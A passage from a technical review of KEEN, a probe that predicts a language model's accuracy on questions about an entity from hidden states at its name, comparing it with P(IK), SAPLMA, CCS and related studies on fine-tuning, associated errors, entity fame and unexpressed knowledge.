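| Questions, Vicuna, KEEN | 0.60 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁶ | 770 | 694 |
| Biographies, Pythia, KEEN | 0.77 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50 | 100 (20% of 500) |
| Biographies, Vicuna, KEEN | 0.66 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 | 100 (20% of 500) |
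| Transfer, Pythia, KEEN | 0.60 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 60 | 500 |
| Transfer, Vicuna, KEEN | 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 500 |
| Transfer, Vicuna, page views | 0.40 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 390 | 500 |

In the last row, the two correlations apparently come from different sets of people, so 0.62 and 0.40 are not cleanly comparable. Min and colleagues report that Vicuna wrote a biography for 76.6% of the 500 people, or 383, which is close to the implied 390. But KEEN's figure for the same model and test implies only about 40 people.

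With 40 people, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.81. With 694 entities, the interval around 0.60 is about 0.55 to 0.65. The biography sample is large enough to show that KEEN's scores are related to accuracy, but too small to show whether KEEN is better than the attention probe or log popularity.

### Which tokens raise the score

A weight on one of 5,120 unnamed numbers is hard to interpret, so Gottesman and Geva trained a second version of KEEN that first converts each hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Geva and colleagues had used the same conversion to find "Marvel" and "Avenger" in the hidden states at the name "Iron Man". The second version has one weight per token but is otherwise unchanged, and it performed about as well as the original. A smaller version, which kept only the 50 most influential tokens, had correlations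 of 0.48 to 0.64 on questions.

Tokens that raise the score include "Senator", "Players" and "Quantum" for Pythia 12B, and "Movie" and "athlet" for Vicuna 13B. Tokens that lower it are often numbers, abbreviations or word endings, such as "16" and "istol". Gottesman and Geva suggest that when a model has little information about an entity, its hidden states promote fewer meaningful tokens. They also read the tokens that raise the score as signs of areas where the model has a lot of knowledge. For example, Pythia's hidden states for Rand Paul and for the Ghanaian politician Amin Amidu Sulemana both strongly promote "Senator". Pythia's accuracy was 0.55 on Paul and 0.67 on Sulemana, against an average of 0.35.

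The positive tokens could also mean that KEEN partly detects what kind of thing an entity is. The question templates vary by type, asking for a film's composer and screenwriter, for example, but for an athlete's sport and citizenship. Mallen and colleagues found that models can often guess the answer to some types of question, such as nationality, from the name alone. A probe could therefore correlate with accuracy by telling athletes from films and learning which get easier questions, without measuring how much the model knows about any particular athlete. Comparing KEEN with a baseline that predicts the average accuracy for each entity's type would show how much of the correlation comes from this.

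### Hedging

Models sometimes reply "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" instead of answering. Gottesman and Geva searched the answers of Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B for a dozen such phrases and found that KEEN's score was lower when the models hedged on a larger share of questions. They suggest that hedging may depend on features of the hidden states similar to those KEEN uses.

But a hedged answer rarely contains the correct answer, so it usually counts as wrong. A model that hedges on half of its questions about someone can hardly score above 50% on them. Any good predictor of accuracy would therefore tend to give lower scores to entities with more hedging, whether or not it is related to the process that causes hedging. Comparing entities with equal accuracy but different amounts of hedging would give better evidence of a shared cause.

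### Teaching a model about an entity

The results so far compare different entities on a fixed model. Gottesman and Geva also tested whether KEEN's score for an entity changed when they changed what the model knew about it. For each of 20 test entities, they separately fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B, meaning they trained it further, on paragraphs from the entity's Wikipedia page. This changed less than 0.5% of the model's parameters. They left the KEEN probe unchanged.

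Accuracy on the target entities rose by 0.16 on average, and their KEEN scores rose by 0.18. This is better evidence than a correlation between entities, because the name and the questions stay the same and only the model changes, so the kind of entity can't explain the increase. But fine-tuning exposes the model to the name many times, so a probe that detected familiarity would respond in much the same way. Two averages over 20 entities also can't show whether the scores rose most for the entities whose accuracy improved most.

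As a side effect, fine-tuning made the model less accurate about 256 other test entities, but their KEEN scores stayed roughly the same. The model may have lost knowledge without KEEN detecting the loss, or the information may still have been in the hidden states but the later layers no longer turned it into answers.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers used a copy of the model they had fine-tuned on a page about Adil Shamoo. They picked 85 other entities on which the model's accuracy had fallen but whose KEEN scores had not. Average accuracy on these entities fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

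Gottesman and Geva then used patching, which copies hidden states from one place in a model to another. In one test, they copied the hidden states at the name from one of layers 20 to 23 into the second-to-last layer of the same fine-tuned model, skipping the layers between. This raised accuracy by 0.24, almost to its original level. In another test, they copied the hidden states of the whole question into the second-to-last layer of the original model, and accuracy rose by 0.27. They conclude that the information survived fine-tuning and that later layers suppressed it.

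These figures probably overstate the recovery. The researchers tried each of the four layers and counted a question as correct if patching any one of them produced the right answer, so the patched model had four chances per question and the unpatched model had one. For some entities, patching produced more right answers than the original model had given. Accuracy on the song "A Whole New World" fell from 0.40 to 0.20 after fine-tuning, then rose to 0.80 with patching at the name. A fair comparison would either use a single layer fixed in advance or give the original model four chances too.

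The 85 entities were also a selected group, so the test can't show how often an unchanged KEEN score means that the information is still there. The test does make it plausible that KEEN tracks what a model's middle and upper layers contain more closely than it tracks what the model will say. The average score of 0.49 was about twice the fine-tuned model's actual accuracy, so it would have misled a user who wanted to know how the model would answer.

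## What KEEN adds and where its estimates fail

The five measures described so far all estimate something that people call knowledge, but they work from different text and judge different things.

| Method | Text the model reads | What the method judges | Labels needed | Changes the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | A question | Whether the model will answer it correctly | Right or wrong, for the model's own sampled answers | Yes, training adjusts the whole model |
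| P(True) | A question and a proposed answer | Whether that answer is correct | None for training, though worked examples in the prompt improve calibration | No |
| SAPLMA | A statement | Whether it is true | True or false, for each training statement | No |
| CCS | A question followed by "Yes", and again by "No" | Which answer is right | None for training, but something must settle which side means "true" | No |
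| KEEN | An entity's name | What share of questions or claims about the entity the model will get right | The model's measured accuracy on each training entity | No |

SAPLMA's labels record whether statements are true, so researchers can reuse them for any model. P(IK) and KEEN use labels that measure one model's performance, so anyone who wants scores for a new model has to test that model first. Gottesman and Geva used about 18,400 questions for KEEN.

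### How much of KEEN is new

KEEN produces its score before the model generates any text. The paper's title emphasises this, but Kadavath and colleagues had already done it with P(IK) in 2022.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, also predicted errors from the request alone, without changing the model. They tested Llama 2 7B on tasks from over 700 datasets, including question answering, translation and summarisation. They labelled a response as faithful or hallucinated only when three automatic measures agreed, which presumably removed the borderline cases and made the task easier. A small network trained on the hidden state at the last token of each request predicted these labels with 84% accuracy on average. Asking Llama 2 whether it could answer was little help, because it nearly always output "yes".

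Gottesman and Geva note that, before KEEN, Yu and colleagues (2024) had used hidden states at the subject's name to train a yes-or-no hallucination detector.

Gottesman and Geva present KEEN's use of one score for many inputs as new. The claim holds against the other methods in the table, since none of them gives a single score that applies to every question about Napoleon. Such a score is useful when nobody knows the questions yet. A developer with a list of 100,000 companies could score each name once, then gather documents about the low-scoring companies before any customer asks about them.

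It is less clear how much accuracy KEEN loses by ignoring the question. Gottesman and Geva cite Azaria and Mitchell, but not Kadavath and colleagues or Burns and colleagues, and they use none of the three earlier methods as a baseline. P(IK) would have been a natural choice. Averaging its scores over 20 questions about Napoleon would estimate the same quantity as KEEN, and the individual scores might also show that the model can't answer the question about his military academy. KEEN would be a substitute that needs less computation if its accuracy came close to that of the average. If it fell well short, a user who already had the questions would do better with P(IK).

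No later study seems to have compared KEEN with P(IK), SAPLMA and CCS on the same entities. Cheang and colleagues came closest. They compared several other detectors with a probe on the hidden states that KEEN uses, but they used it to detect individual wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues found that their linear probe, which resembles SAPLMA, ranked answers better than P(True), the best of the methods based on output probabilities, for all three models and all four kinds of question.

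### What a score for a name leaves out

KEEN gives every question about an entity the same score. In the earlier example, all 20 questions about Napoleon would get 0.55. Even if that estimate of the average were perfect, KEEN would detect which of the 20 answers are wrong no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5 (counting ties as half). It can only help sort questions about different entities.

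Gottesman and Geva suggest that future work could estimate knowledge of narrower topics, such as Napoleon's military career. This would help, but each topic would need its own questions and labels. If topics were so narrow that each contained only one question, the method would estimate the same thing as P(IK).

Some questions, such as Gottesman and Geva's example "How does exercise influence mental health?", have no entity for KEEN to score. For a question with two entities, such as "What did Napoleon and Goethe discuss when they met?", KEEN gives two scores but no rule for combining them. A model could also know a lot about both men but nothing about their meeting.

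KEEN also requires someone to have already picked out the names. Software can do this, but it takes extra computation and makes mistakes. Because KEEN always places the name after the same fixed phrase, its score doesn't depend on the rest of the user's text. It would give "Michael Jordan" the same score whether the user meant the basketball player or the computer scientist. It would also give Napoleon the same score whether or not the user had pasted in an article about him, while P(IK) tends to rise when the prompt contains a relevant article.

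Finally, KEEN requires access to the model's hidden states. Companies that offer a model only through a website or programming interface don't usually provide this, though they could run KEEN themselves. Gottesman and Geva tested models released between 2019 and 2023, the largest with 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on much larger and newer ones.

### Errors that come from real associations

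Cheang and colleagues used 12,293 factual prompts to separate errors driven by a strong association with the subject, such as saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago, from other errors. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted the error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

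They then tested how well five detectors could distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name, as in KEEN | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe at the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
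| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

KEEN might not reach even the 0.65 that the probe at the name scored on LLaMA's associated errors, because some prompts, such as "The name of the father of ... is", put part of the question before the name.

The low scores on associated errors are a serious problem for a method that judges single answers, since it must distinguish "Obama was born in Chicago" from "Obama studied in Chicago". KEEN doesn't need to make this distinction because it predicts an average, and associated errors are already counted in the measured accuracy it trains on. In Cheang and colleagues' data, LLaMA was right on 5% of prompts about the least popular subjects and 52% of those about the most popular. Associated errors made up 1% and 14% of answers in these two groups, respectively. A probe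 could predict both accuracies well without detecting any individual associated error, as long as it learned how common such errors usually are.

KEEN's estimates would be wrong when two entities have similar hidden states but the model's associations are wrong more often for one than for the other. Suppose a model has a strong association for 15 of 20 questions about each of two politicians, and gets the other five wrong. If 12 of the 15 associations give the right answer for the first politician and only six do for the second, the model's accuracy is 60% on the first and 30% on the second. A probe that detected only how many associations the model has would predict about 45% for both. Gottesman and Geva do not separate errors by type, so it is unclear how often this happens.

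Someone who looks up answers only for low-scoring entities will mostly skip the famous ones. But in Cheang and colleagues' data, LLaMA was still wrong on 48% of prompts about the most popular subjects (14% associated errors and 34% unassociated). A cut-off on the entity's score would miss both types, while a detector that uses the whole prompt might catch many of the unassociated errors.

### The model's knowledge or the entity's fame

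A high KEEN score for Napoleon could mean that this particular model has learned a lot about him, or that he is so famous that almost any model would do well. KEEN predicted accuracy better than page views did, but page views are an imperfect measure of fame. Fine-tuning a model on an entity's Wikipedia page raised the entity's score, so the score depends at least partly on the model. KEEN lacks a test with two models, like the one Kadavath and colleagues ran for P(IK). They found that most of P(IK)'s predictive power was not specific to the model.

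Ji and colleagues tested their own method this way, predicting Llama 2's errors from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral 7B. Accuracy fell from 82.55% to 81% on question answering, and by less than four percentage points on dialogue, summarisation and translation. Llama 2's own hidden states were consistently a little better, but Mistral's also contained most of the useful information.

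In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025), Sharma, Jin and colleagues went further and predicted what a model knows without using its hidden states. They took true facts from two databases, DBpedia and YAGO, wrote them as sentences and asked several models whether each one was true or false. They then used a separate model, built for tasks such as search, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers called a text embedding. From this embedding, they trained a linear layer to predict whether the model under study would judge the fact correctly. For comparison, they made the same predictions from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, following Azaria and Mitchell. The table gives the AUROC, using the best of six text embeddings in each row.

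| Facts from | Model whose answers they predicted | From Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states | From the best text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| DBpedia | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| YAGO | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| YAGO | GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.65 |

In the first and third rows, another model's embedding predicted Llama's answers better than Llama's own hidden states did. The hidden states don't necessarily contain less information, because the baseline may have been a weak probe. The samples were also small, at roughly 700 and 1,100 facts before the researchers set some aside for testing. The paper also reports accuracies of up to about 90%, but these are less informative. On DBpedia, three of the embeddings had exactly the same accuracy for GPT-4o mini, probably because they gave nearly every fact the same label.

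The embeddings may work because they reflect which facts are widely known or which kinds of fact are easy, or because the models that produced them learned from much the same text as the models under study. Sharma and colleagues add that the training data for the embeddings may include text written by GPT models. If any of these explanations is right, a good prediction does not require information specific to one model.

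Their experiment concerns single facts, so it doesn't show that an outside embedding of the name "Napoleon" would match KEEN, though such an embedding would be an easy baseline to add. Another test would need little new data, since Gottesman and Geva have already scored six models on entities from the same dataset. They could check whether the difference between two models' KEEN scores for an entity predicts the difference in their accuracy, which it would not do if KEEN measured only fame.

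Cheang and colleagues' results also suggest that fame explains much of the probe's performance. For unassociated errors on LLaMA, page views alone had an AUROC of 0.87, close to the 0.91 of the probe at the name. On Mistral, page views did slightly better than the probe, 0.84 to 0.81. The probe was clearly better than page views only on LLaMA's associated errors, where neither predicted errors well.

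Alternatively, the hidden state at a name may mainly reflect whether the model has seen the name before. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested for this using Pythia models, whose training text is public. They replaced real names with invented ones from a similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. In samples they checked, the real names typically appeared about 100 to 2,000 times in the training text, depending on the type of fact, and the invented ones at most twice. Linear probes at the last token of the name distinguished real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters.

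This supports KEEN's choice of where to look, but a model can recognise a name without knowing about its bearer. It could have seen a cyclist's name hundreds of times in lists of race results without learning where he was born. The probes may also have picked up on how the invented names sound, since another language model wrote them all. KEEN was trained only on real entities, and nobody seems to have tested whether it gives invented ones low scores.

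Srinivas and colleagues also found that the Pythia models did not hold back when a name was unfamiliar, even though their hidden states contained that information. This is a reason to want an external score. The models usually gave specific answers about the invented entities, such as a particular birthplace, when they could have written something safe like "his hometown". The larger models preferred a wrong specific answer even when the researchers offered a correct general one.

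A probe can also succeed by detecting things that are visible without access to the model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write conclusions to logic problems. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could see many of the errors.

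KEEN avoids this problem because it runs before there is an answer to read. But Villuri and colleagues also tried to predict success before the model answered, and four simple measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new types of problem. Logic problems are very different from questions about Napoleon, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests testing KEEN against more than page views. A stronger baseline would combine everything that is easy to look up about an entity, such as its type, the length of its name and the number of Wikipedia editions that cover it.

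### Knowledge that a model does not express

KEEN learns from the answers a model gives, so a fact the model holds but fails to produce counts as missing. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model's most likely answer was BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, and none of 1,000 sampled answers was "Volvo Buses". P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. The probe on the hidden states ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. KEEN's training data would record this fact as unknown to Gemma.

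KEEN's target is too low by their definition of knowledge, and the gap is much larger for some models, such as Gemma, than for others, such as Llama. Two models with KEEN scores of 0.4 for the same entity could therefore hold quite different amounts of information about it. This isn't a defect for someone who wants to know how often the model will be right.

Some apparent hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output probabilities but obscured by a badly placed cut-off between answers. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" every time, although half did not follow. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the output probabilities for "YES" and "NO" already had an AUROC of 0.89, and shifting the cut-off between them raised accuracy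 from 50% to 81%. The gap that Gekhman and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, because they compared how well each method ranked answers, and moving a cut-off does not change a ranking.

The gap between the knowledge stored in a model and the knowledge that appears in its answers can also change after the probe is trained. KEEN learns how hidden states in one version of a model relate to the usual accuracy of its answers. That relationship no longer held for some entities after Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2, so a developer who trains a model further should test the model again on a sample of entities before relying on the old probe.
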